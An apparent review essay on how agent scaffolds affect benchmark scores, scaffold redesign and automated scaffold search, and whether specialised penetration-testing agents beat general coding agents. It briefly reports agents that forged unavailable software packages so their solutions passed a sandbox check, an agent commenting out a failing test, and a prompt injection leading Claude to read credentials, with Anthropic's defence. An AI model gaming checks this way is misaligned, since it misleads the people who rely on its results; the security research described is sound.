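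A scaffold can also change how the model approaches a problem. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared agents that try to reproduce published research results. When something went wrong, agents using Codex repaired the original code directly 82% of the time. Agents using another scaffold, CORE-Agent, did so 49% of the time and were more likely to write a replacement. Among problems where agents had tried both approaches, direct repairs succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%. In such cases it makes little sense to try to separate the model's contribution to a success from the scaffold's.

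### Why the studies disagree

Applying the same formula to the published averages makes the disagreement easier to understand:

| Scores compared | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: three similar models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Dan and colleagues: two strong models and Inkling | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Yao and colleagues: all ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Yao and colleagues: without the two small local models | 31% | 28% | 41% |
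| *Finding the Right Fit*, Terminal-Bench 4: five models | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| *Finding the Right Fit*, Terminal-Bench 4: Claude and GPT only | 42% | 13% | 46% |

(Rounding makes the last row add up to 101%. Where each task ran only once, the interaction also includes luck.)

The last two rows use the same tasks and scaffolds. Leaving out the three weaker models cuts the model's share of the variance from 88% to 42%, although no score has changed. A variance share therefore describes the set of systems compared and doesn't carry over to a different set. Likewise, including a deliberately bare scaffold will increase the scaffold's share, while comparing three polished products will reduce it.

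The apparent size of the scaffold's effect depends just as much on the measure. The 0.3% that Dan and colleagues report is a share of the variance in single outcomes, each a success or a failure. Most of that variance comes from task difficulty and luck. If one scaffold succeeds on 80% of tasks and another on 90%, a difference few developers would ignore, the choice of scaffold explains only 2% of the variance in single outcomes. Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 7.8 comes from average scores, in which most of the luck cancels out. On averages, the scaffold's share in Dan and colleagues' data rises from 0.3% to 9%, although the model still matters far more.

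Partial credit can also make scaffolds look more alike than they are. GLM-5.3's average score on Harness-Bench differed by 8.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed in full differed by 13.5 points. Yao and colleagues also tested choosing a scaffold separately for each model. On held-out tasks, this raised the full-completion rate by about 2.6 points over using one good scaffold for all the models, but barely changed the average score.

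Limits on steps and time explain some of the remaining differences. Zhang and colleagues limited each run to 50 steps and each reply to 4,096 tokens, so an agent that wasted steps on malformed calls could easily run out of them. Dan and colleagues set no step limit and gave agents 50 minutes, which left more time to recover from a clumsy scaffold. Task type matters too. Software repair gives frequent feedback through tests, and its tools are familiar to every recent model. The widest gaps for strong models appeared in office work, web research and unusually hard command-line tasks, although these studies also used different scaffolds.

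Together, the results support a narrower claim than Zhang and colleagues make. For a strong model in a mature scaffold, switching to another mature scaffold usually changes the success rate by less than ten percentage points and changes the cost proportionally more. But some pairings of model and scaffold can do far worse, and neither the model's ranking nor the scaffold's reputation reliably predicts which ones will.

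### What a benchmark score should disclose

Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem if all of them run under one scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how well a benchmark ranks models when the ranking is supposed to hold under other scaffolds too:

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model×task / t + V_model×scaffold / s + V_rest / (t × s))

Each V is a variance, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. A value of 1 means that the scores order the models perfectly, and 0 means that they contain no information about the order. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but not the third. If the model-scaffold interaction is as large as the lasting differences between models, a benchmark with one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has. Two scaffolds raise the limit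 to 0.67 and four raise it to 0.8.

Hardy and colleagues applied this approach to 22 benchmarks. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems, each a fixed model in a fixed scaffold, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Adding infinitely many similar tasks with the same choice of scaffolds would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks would raise the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

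A company that wants to buy a finished agent can therefore rely on scores for complete systems, provided its tasks resemble the benchmark's. Anyone who wants to compare models needs to run them all under one scaffold or under the same several scaffolds. Using one scaffold takes fewer runs, but the choice of scaffold can change which model ranks first. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 30 points higher than Claude Opus 5 under Pi, but Claude scored higher under OpenHands. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models under at least two scaffolds and reporting the number of ranking reversals alongside the scores.

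They also propose that every benchmark entry come with a "harness card" listing the step and time limits, the tools and their error messages, the rules for shortening the context, the retry and stopping rules, the logs, the checks on the output, and the permissions. The card for their own full scaffold, for example, lists a limit of 50 steps, a context of 32,000 tokens, summaries of older steps, three attempts at a failed tool call, and a return to one of the last three saved states when something goes wrong. Readers could tell from this card that a rival score obtained with 200 steps isn't comparable.

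The card should also state the exact model version and reasoning setting, the number of runs per task and the treatment of crashed runs, which made the difference between 14 and 28 points in Starace's results. It should also state whether the agent had network access and where grading took place. When Dan and colleagues cut off the internet, some agents forged the software packages they could no longer download. Their solutions passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed in a clean one.

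Vats and Golev would add tokens per solved task, the time taken and how runs failed. In their runs, Goose mostly failed by stopping without a solution, whereas OpenHands more often submitted a wrong one. This difference matters because a user can see at once that an agent has stopped without a solution, but has to check a submitted solution to find out that it is wrong.

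## Why are scaffolds rebuilt for each task and each new model?

Developers often have to rebuild a working scaffold for a new task or a new model because parts of its code are too specific. Some code works only in one environment, such as one cloud service, some contains knowledge of one domain, and some compensates for a weakness of one model. The server agent could easily have all three. It can check only machines that its network can reach, and its instructions may list the hours when the company's servers are busiest. It may also have to remind a weak model to make the upgrade call it has announced, and a better model would remove only the need for this reminder.

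### Seven systems and a cloud that closed

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built cyber reasoning systems that could find, confirm and patch bugs in real open-source software, and all seven published their code. More than six months later, the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that built them, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

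The researchers examined all seven codebases and found that each team had written its own software to start containers, pass data between components, limit spending on model calls and test patches. Five teams used the same program, LiteLLM, to send requests to different models, but each wrote its own budget controls. All seven systems also targeted the cloud environment that the competition had provided on Microsoft's Azure and later shut down. The winner, ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it called Azure's interface during a run to add capacity. Nobody could take a component out of one system and use it in another. A researcher who wanted to combine the bug finder from ATLANTIS with the patch writer from Buttercup, another finalist, would have had to rewrite one inside the other.

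"Largely unusable" is a little strong for some of the systems. Three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had published a guide to running its system locally, but ATLANTIS had no standalone version or local guide.

Chin and colleagues built a framework, also called OSS-CRS, that supplies the shared services once, and moved three of ATLANTIS's bug-finding subsystems to it. They replaced the cloud management software with ordinary containers on one machine, merged three gateways for model requests into one, and rewrote the calls to the competition's scoring system. The main bug-finding logic stayed almost unchanged. The work took about one person-day for the Java subsystem, three for the multi-language subsystem, and more than four for the C subsystem, whose build process relied most heavily on the competition's setup. Newcomers might take much longer, because they would first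 have to understand ATLANTIS's internal architecture. The researchers left out some components, including one that works out what input would reach a given part of a program. It caused compatibility problems on various projects and had contributed only 1.7% of ATLANTIS's results in the competition.

Chin and colleagues ran the port on eight open-source projects, with 24 hours and a budget of $50 in model calls for each. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. At the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded about the other six. This is good evidence that the port works, although they don't compare it with the original system on the same projects. The framework also depends on target projects following the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing open-source software. More than 1,000 projects do, so this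 dependency is much safer than one on a temporary cloud.

*Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a smaller version of the problem in Anthropic's hosted agents. The scaffold, the log and the sandbox originally shared one container, and the scaffold was built on the assumption that everything the agent worked on was in that container. Customers who wanted an agent to work inside their own private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the scaffold themselves. Anthropic then moved the scaffold out and turned the sandbox into another tool, which takes a name and an input and returns text, so the scaffold no longer depends on where the sandbox is. The median wait for the first output also fell by roughly 60%, because sessions now create a sandbox only when they need one.

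### Code that compensates for a weak model

The web hosting company Vercel has an internal agent, d0, that answers employees' questions about business data by writing database queries. Its developers expected the model to get lost in complicated tables, so they gave it tools for finding tables, planning queries, checking syntax and other tasks. They had to patch the agent for every unusual case and retune it after every model update. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (2025) describes how they then deleted most of this scaffolding. The code listings show 17 tools before the change and two after. One runs shell commands on the files that describe the data, and the other runs the finished query.

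The old version succeeded on four of five test questions and the new one on all five, while the average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds. One extra success could easily be luck. The reported step counts are also inconsistent, because one old run took 100 steps, so the average over five runs should be at least 20, but Vercel reports about 12. Both listings use Claude Opus 4.5, so the test suggests that the old tools hindered that model, but it doesn't show that they had ever helped a weaker one.

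Vercel thinks the change worked only because its data files were already well organised and documented. A follow-up by Vercel and the evaluation company Braintrust, *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, found that direct database queries were faster and used fewer tokens than shell commands on structured data with a clear layout. Shell commands were more useful for exploring and checking results.

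Anthropic's redesigns are better evidence about whether new models make scaffolds obsolete, because the model did change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. Compaction didn't fix this, so the scaffold periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent with handover notes. Opus 4.5 didn't wrap up early, so the resets only added cost and delay.

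In March 2026, Anthropic described a scaffold for building whole applications with three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application and reports faults. At first, the generator built one feature at a time in sprints, and the evaluator graded each sprint. When Opus 4.6 arrived, the developer removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. The developer kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it, and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks that the new model could already do reliably, but it still caught real faults. In a music production program, for example, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button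 didn't record anything.

The developer had first tried removing many parts at once. The result was worse, and it was hard to tell which parts mattered, so he or she switched to removing one at a time. This is the right method, but the conclusions rest on one person's judgement of a few long runs. The music program alone took about four hours and $124, so repeated trials are slow and expensive.

Better models can also make a scaffold component more useful. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The model writes the summaries used in compaction, so a model that is better at selecting what to keep benefits more from it.

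Researchers haven't settled whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites one published prediction that the strongest model will gain most from a scaffold and another that the gains will shrink. Its tests cover only small models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, and the choice of scaffold mattered at every size tested. The Anthropic developer expects the useful designs to move to harder tasks instead of disappearing, which fits what happened to the evaluator.

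### What a better model doesn't replace

Permissions, sandboxes and logs differ from sprints and resets because they limit or record what an agent does. A more capable agent needs them at least as much. According to a later account from Vercel, its d0 still queries the company's data warehouse through a read-only schema, so it can't change the data.

Some specialised tools also remain useful because they have named arguments, which the scaffold can check, show to a user or log. A shell command, by contrast, reaches the scaffold as a single string, whether it lists files or deletes them. Anthropic therefore suggests dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse. By this standard, the server agent should keep its upgrade tool even if the model could do the upgrade from the command line.

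Some protections, such as those for access credentials, should not depend on a model's limits. In Anthropic's original design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the tokens for accessing other services. A prompt injection, which is text that a model reads and wrongly treats as instructions, only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach instead of narrowing their rights. It points out that narrower rights assume Claude can't do much with a limited token, and that this assumption gets weaker as Claude improves. For outside tools, a separate proxy now fetches the credentials and makes the call.

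The session log also moved outside the scaffold. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy can read the log and continue from the last event. The log keeps messages that compaction removes from the context window, so a later scaffold can retrieve them.

Models have taken over some of the safety checking. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second Claude reads each shell command and judges whether it is safe. Anthropic recommends auto mode only where users trust the general direction of the task, and still sees a role for dedicated tools in some high-stakes actions.

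### Knowledge that belongs to one domain

*Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) advises developers to turn each mistake they observe into a permanent rule. For example, if an agent comments out a failing test, developers should forbid this in the standing instructions and add a script that checks for it before the code is saved. The resulting scaffold reflects one project's history of failures, so another team can't simply download it.

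A better model may need fewer of these rules, but it still has to be given a company's private conventions. Later training can, however, add public knowledge. Anthropic's developer had to write detailed instructions for building AI agents into applications because the techniques were too recent for Claude's training data to cover well, but a later model may not need those instructions. For a related evaluator that judged web page designs, the developer had to put personal taste into written grading criteria and examples with detailed scores.

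Where the developer stores such knowledge affects how much work a new model causes. Knowledge written into a tool's code is lost when the developer removes the tool. Vercel kept the definitions of its business data in plain files, so it still had them after removing 16 tools.

### Letting an agent rewrite the scaffold

If scaffolds need constant revision, a coding agent could do the revising. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, built a system that works as follows, with the language model inside the scaffold held fixed:

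1. The system runs a few existing scaffolds on a set of search tasks. It saves each one's code, its scores and its traces, including prompts, tool calls and replies.
2. A coding agent, the proposer, searches these files for the causes of failures and writes new scaffolds.
3. The system checks that each new scaffold has the required interface, runs it on the search tasks and saves the results in the same way.
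4. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the scaffolds that no other candidate beats on every goal, such as accuracy and the amount of context used.

The proposer, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, typically tried about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds over a few hours. Failed candidates stay in the files because they can explain later failures. In one search, the first two candidates each combined a structural fix with a prompt change, and both did worse than the starting point. The proposer identified the prompt change as the likely cause, tested the structural fixes separately, and eventually found a safer addition that became the best candidate.

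Raw traces helped the proposer much more than summaries did. On text classification, the median candidate scored 50.0% when the proposer had raw traces, 34.6% when it had only code and scores, and 34.9% when it had code, scores and written summaries. The summaries apparently left out the details that explained the failures.

| Test | Best scaffold found | Comparison | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
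| Text classification, three datasets | 48.6% | 40.9%, ACE (designed by hand) | Examples |
| Text classification, nine datasets | 73.1% | 70.2%, ACE | Datasets |
| Olympiad-level mathematics, average of five models | 38.8% | 37.5%, standard keyword search | Problems and four of the models |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 74.7%, Terminus-KIRA (designed by hand) | Nothing |

The first row shows a large gain, and the scaffold used less than a quarter as much context as ACE. Most of the gain came from one dataset, on criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. The next two rows show that a scaffold can transfer to new tasks and models, but with a smaller advantage. The last row is weak evidence, because the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks and the lead is only one or two tasks. Lee and colleagues defend reusing the tasks as normal practice on that benchmark,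 and they checked the code for answers to specific tasks. Another hand-built scaffold had a reported score of 81.8%, but they couldn't reproduce it from the public code.

*Harness^2* (2026) reports a similar gain on office, web and coding tasks, where automated changes raised the average score of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the added skills, which are instructions the agent can open when needed, lowered the score to 75.5, while removing the prompt changes lowered it only to 79.3.

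### Does the agent solve new problems?

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked whether such searches help agents solve new problems or only make them succeed more often on problems they could already solve. They used Meta-Harness to optimise several scaffolds, then ran each test task 64 or 128 times to compare the single-run success rate (pass@1) with the share of tasks solved at least once (pass@64 or pass@128).

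In a test on 100 legal cases, the model had to name the criminal charges. The optimised scaffold raised the pass@1 of GPT-OSS-20B by 25 percentage points, to 16 points above the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the original scaffold. With 64 attempts per case, however, the small model solved 56 cases, up from 53 with its original scaffold, while the large one solved 60. The small model solved seven new cases but no longer solved four others, and 21 of the 25 points came from cases it could already solve with the original scaffold.

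HotpotQA tests agents on questions that need several articles. In one experiment with looser limits on each attempt, an optimised scaffold raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 on hard questions, but the model solved fewer of them within 128 attempts than with the original scaffold. Under the normal limits, two optimised scaffolds solved 70.7% and 73.2% of the hard questions, compared with 70.7% for the original and 78.0% for the larger Qwen3-32B. These percentages fit a set of just 41 questions, so the gaps are probably only one to three questions. Focusing the search on hard questions raised pass@1 on them from 56.9% to 59.3%, but didn't increase the number solved within 128 attempts.

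Optimisation doesn't always have this limit. On hard tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps, it raised pass@128 from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. A scaffold seems most likely to make new problems solvable when it changes what information the model can reach. For example, one HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and didn't find the necessary article in any of 128 runs. The optimised one searched for the name it had just discovered, found the article in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122.

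For a company that runs an agent once per task, a higher pass@1 is an improvement even if the agent solves no new tasks. The lost cases matter more in work such as searching for security holes, where one success among many attempts is enough.

Kim, Seo and colleagues also found less transfer than Lee and colleagues had. At 64 attempts, their optimised text classifier scored 6 to 11 points below the original on all three new datasets. One of these failures came from a rule in its code. For datasets with at least 30 short labels, it used a prompt that allows several answers. This suits legal cases, which can involve several charges, but Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, requires exactly one label per question. When a customer in the United States asked for a new card, it gave two labels and was marked wrong. The search had written knowledge of one domain into a rule that looked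 general. A developer can read such a rule, which is much harder with knowledge inside a model's weights.

### Training the model to fit the scaffold

Developers can also train the model to use the tools, by letting it attempt many tasks and reinforcing the behaviour that succeeds. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that this training has taught models to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop, which scaffolds used to do for them. It calls this hypothesis "Post-training ate the harness". The hypothesis is consistent with Anthropic no longer using sprints, but nobody has isolated training as the cause.

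Such training can tie a model to one scaffold. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained two small models on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. They then merged its 13 tools into five and updated the descriptions in the prompt, but kept the tasks the same. For example, the command `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. With the new tools, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with a minimal scaffold succeeded on 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the same model without this training.

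A second training method gave much better results on the original tools, but the model still performed badly when the tools changed. With the minimal scaffold, 81% of its calls were invalid, and it often invented tools such as `GoTo`. A copy trained with detailed tool descriptions and a list of the tools usable at each step wrote valid calls 96% of the time, and its success rate fell only from 86.9% to 69.6%. Adding the detailed scaffold after training recovered little of the benefit. Under the first training method, the larger model scored 22.5 points lower this way than when it trained with that scaffold from the start.

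The models were small, and the game supplied the list of usable tools, which few real environments could do. A similar experiment in a simulated online shop produced the same general pattern, but neither experiment shows how strongly the best commercial models depend on their scaffolds.

The evidence for those is indirect. Osmani says that changing a tool's logic sometimes causes strange regressions, which he attributes to training with the scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* cites an experiment called Polar, in which training the same model improved its score by 22.6 points under Codex but only 0.6 under Qwen Code, the scaffold from the model's developer. The model may already have learnt most of what it could from training with Qwen Code. But familiarity doesn't make a scaffold the best choice. In the Terminal-Bench 2 results that Lee and colleagues list, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% with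 Claude Code and more than 70% with several scaffolds from other developers, some of whom had tuned theirs for the benchmark.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model to edit its scaffold as well as solve tasks. Its eight-billion-parameter model did about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification, without a stronger model to propose changes to the scaffold. A company could run such a model cheaply, but it might have to repeat the training if it later replaced the model or the tools.

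## Do purpose-built penetration-testing agents outperform general ones?

Researchers have run purpose-built penetration-testing agents and plain coding agents on the same security tasks, so this is a good field for testing whether a specialised scaffold is worth building. With the same model, the best purpose-built agents have solved somewhat more web security tasks per attempt than a plain coding agent, but plain coding agents with newer models have since passed those scores. The leading tests on whole simulated networks compare models, not scaffolds, so they don't show how much a specialised scaffold would help there.

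### Five designs and 200 failed runs

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu et al., February 2026) compared five open-source systems. PentestGPT, Deng's earlier system, suggests steps to a human operator and keeps a written tree of tasks. AutoPT is a single agent that moves through a fixed set of states. PentestAgent and VulnBot divide the work among several agents, and PentestAgent also looks up reference documents. Cochise specialises in Active Directory, the Microsoft software many companies use to manage their users and computers.

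The researchers ran each system with four models on three benchmarks. The first, published by the security company XBOW, is a set of 104 small web applications, each with a hidden flag. The second has 13 practice machines that the agent must fully control. The third, GOAD, simulates a company network with five hosts. With GPT-5, the five systems solved 40% to 49% of the XBOW tasks, gained full control of four to eight of the 13 machines, and compromised one or two of GOAD's five hosts.

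Two researchers independently labelled the causes of 200 failed runs, 40 from each system, and then settled their disagreements. They classed 42% of the failures as capability gaps, in which the agent described the right approach but lacked the tool for it, got the command's syntax wrong or misread the output. The other 58% were failures of planning and of keeping track of the task. In these runs, the agent had used its tools successfully earlier but then forgot a password it had found (18% of all failures), committed too early to one approach (16%), collected information without acting on it (12%), or completed separate stages without connecting them (12%).

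Better tools can close a capability gap because the agent has already identified what to do. When Deng and colleagues added the missing tool documentation to PentestGPT, its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. But documentation doesn't help an agent choose between several leads or recall a password from an hour ago. Planning failures also made up a larger share of all failures when tasks were longer. The share was about a third on XBOW, where most tasks take one to three steps, and 79% on GOAD, where a successful attack takes five to ten.

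### What the difficulty estimates changed

Deng and colleagues attribute the planning failures to a single cause, which is that agents can't tell whether a path needs three more steps or thirty. Their new system, PentestGPT v2, therefore keeps a tree of possible paths outside the model and gives each one a difficulty score:

difficulty = 0.3 H + 0.3 (1 − E) + 0.2 C + 0.2 (1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of the steps remaining, scaled from 0 to 1 across the open paths. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for something the agent has confirmed. C is the share of the context window in use, and S is the success rate on the path so far. If a path's score is below 0.3, the agent tries to exploit the weakness. If it is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information, and between those values the model chooses which to do. The scaffold drops a path if its score is still above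 0.8 after three attempts.

Suppose a path looks short (H = 0.2) and well supported (E = 0.8), with C = 0.3 and S = 0.5. It scores 0.28, so the agent pursues it. After several failures, the values might be H = 0.9, E = 0.4, C = 0.5 and S = 0.2, which raises the score to 0.71, and the agent goes back to exploring. H is relative because, in a pilot study, the model's estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the paths fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71).

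The researchers then added the parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5.2:

| Configuration | XBOW tasks | Machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell access and a simple loop | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Adding 38 tools with defined inputs and outputs | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Adding difficulty estimates and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Adding a separate store of discovered facts | 85% | 12 | 4 |

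The tools helped most on the short web tasks and made no difference on GOAD, which fits the analysis of failures. The third row combines the difficulty estimates with the tree search, so it doesn't show the effect of the estimates alone. In a smaller test on 30 examples, the system completed 73.8% of subtasks when difficulty counted against a path and 68.4% when it didn't. The estimates probably helped, though the researchers had tuned the system on those same examples.

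On the practice machines, PentestGPT v2 also went only 5.1 steps down a path on average before changing course, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT, and explored 7.8 branches instead of 3.2. The paper's introduction states that difficulty assessment reduced planning failures from 58% to 27%, but the results section doesn't describe that test, so the table is better evidence.

The researchers acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a hopeless path from a merely unfamiliar one. PentestGPT v2 failed on one practice machine because the target used an undocumented protocol. The agent had found the right path, but the scaffold dropped it after three failed attempts.

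Deng and colleagues also entered PentestGPT v2 in a live competition on Hack The Box, a training platform, between May and August 2025. It solved all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two in the top category. The machines were new and had no public solutions, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

### Do better models erase the differences between designs?

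Deng and colleagues argue that most earlier designs compensate for weaknesses that newer models don't have. For example, summaries help a model with a small context window, and separate roles help one that follows long instructions badly. As evidence, they cite scores on XBOW, which ranged across designs from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The best design's relative lead over the worst fell by about half, from 44% to 22.5%.

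The gap between the best and worst designs only fell from 12 percentage points with GPT-4o to 9 with GPT-5. A relative lead tends to shrink when all scores rise, because the same gap is a smaller fraction of a higher score. The worst design failed 20% more often than the best with GPT-4o and 18% more often with GPT-5, which is almost no change. Each score is the best of three trials, and XBOW results in the paper's later tests varied by two or three points between trials, so the three-point fall could be chance.

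The other results don't support convergence either. The paper reports that the gap on the 13 machines narrowed from two machines to one, but this leaves out Cochise, which took over four machines with either model. With Cochise included, the range widened from 4–6 machines to 4–8. The four older general designs scored between 50% and 61% on XBOW with GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode. PentestGPT v2 scored 85% with the same model, so designs could still differ a great deal.

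The paper better supports a different criticism of the older designs, that most of them added little or nothing to what GPT-5.2 could do with a command line. The simple loop in the first row of the table scored 54%, more than PentestGPT and AutoPT and only two points less than VulnBot. To find out whether PentestGPT v2 adds more, we need to compare it with a good general agent.

### Ordinary coding agents on the same tasks

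In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) selected 30 XBOW tasks and solved them by hand so they could see where each agent went wrong. They built three GPT-5 agents of increasing complexity. The simplest was a single loop with shell and Python tools. The second added an evaluator that could reject a proposed action before it ran. The third also had a planner, which explored the target and wrote a plan for the other two parts to follow. For comparison, they also ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5.

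The three custom agents and Claude Code each solved 19 of the 30 tasks. However, the custom agents had three runs at each task and got credit if any run succeeded, while Claude Code had only one because of its usage limits. In a single run, the custom agents solved an average of 15.0, 16.7 and 17.7 tasks, so Claude Code did slightly better per run. Claude Code also used a different model, and 30 tasks is a small sample, so the tie is weak evidence of which scaffold is better.

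The three custom agents are easier to compare because they all used GPT-5. The number of tasks they solved in all three runs, which is the count used for pass^3, rose from 12 to 14 to 16 as the researchers added structure. The average cost per task fell from $0.90 to $0.59, although each run took nearly three times as long. The planner and evaluator helped the agents solve tasks more consistently but did not enable them to solve new ones. Kim, Seo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they optimised scaffolds automatically.

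*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers ran unmodified coding agents on all 104 XBOW tasks, planted a new random flag each time, and compared the results with published scores for purpose-built systems on the same model. One was MAPTA, which has separate roles for coordinating the work, doing it and confirming the result.

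| Model | Purpose-built system | Plain Codex, average run | Plain Codex, solved in at least one of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MAPTA, 76.9% | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | PentestGPT v2, 85% | 79.8% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | No matching result | 92.3% | 95.2% |

MAPTA leads by 9.6 points and PentestGPT v2 by 5.2. PentestGPT v2's lead is probably overstated, because its 85% was the best of three trials that averaged 83%. Comparing averages reduces its lead to about three points. MAPTA was also cheaper, at $0.21 per task versus $0.27 for Codex. Some of the remaining difference could come from the setup, since Dhakal and colleagues set different spending limits, had to repair about 40 of the tasks and didn't rerun the purpose-built systems.

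Switching to a newer model raised the score more than either specialised scaffold did. Plain Codex scored 12.5 points higher with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, and so overtook MAPTA with GPT-5. With GPT-5.5, Codex also passed PentestGPT v2's best published score of 91%, achieved with Claude Opus 4.5. The XBOW tasks are public, so the newer models' training data may include discussions of them, and randomising the flags doesn't rule that out.

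The choice of general agent mattered about as much as specialisation. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 tasks in each of its two runs, while OpenCode solved 57 and 54 and Pi solved 58 and 46. Adding a detailed security prompt to Codex lowered its scores to 64 and 58, and a different version lowered them to 60 and 68. Developers therefore can't assume that telling a general agent to behave like a penetration tester will help.

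General agents do well at penetration testing partly because the purpose-built ones use much the same tools. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration-testing systems, lists a shell and a Python environment as the general tools that most of these systems share. Any coding agent has both, and model developers compete hard to make their models better at using them.

The same results contradict some of the limits proposed in the Bouchari study. Bouchari and colleagues found that their best agent and Claude Code failed in the same categories, and concluded that language models have fundamental limits in how they reason about security. They attributed the failures on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run code in another user's browser, to the lack of a browser. But plain Codex succeeded in 72% of its attempts at such tasks with GPT-5, the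 same model, and in 96% with GPT-5.5. It also succeeded in 86% of its attempts with GPT-5.5 at tasks about flaws in an application's business rules. The Bouchari study had only three tasks in each of these categories, and they may have been unusually hard, but its agents' failures on them can't reflect a general limit of language models. Dhakal and colleagues give no separate figure for race conditions, where success depends on the timing of simultaneous requests, so that limit may still hold.

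### From single tasks to whole networks

Capture-the-flag tasks were the standard measure for several years. Cybench, which Stanford researchers published in 2024, contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. Specialised tools helped the models of that period. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) credits an agent called EnIGMA with the best results of its time on Cybench and two similar collections, after its developers gave it an interactive debugger and a lasting network connection. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, has since come close to the maximum score on Cybench, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best systems.

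The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to plan and carry out an entire attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it in six of ten runs and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

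These results contradict part of the analysis by Deng and colleagues, who list planning over more than ten steps among the problems that remain however strong the model is. In its two posts, AISI doesn't name the scaffold it used for the ranges or mention an attack tree or difficulty estimates. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI says only that it used a simple agent scaffold with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and that both choices lead it to underestimate what the models can do.

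A general scaffold's performance can depend heavily on its token budget and memory. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents had up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a compaction tool that let them use the extra budget. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens. AISI couldn't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, but with the same type of scaffold, newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did. Stopping agents early in a benchmark, as Bouchari and colleagues did after 50 steps, may therefore underrate agents that work slowly but would eventually succeed.

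On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. It has much stronger defences than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

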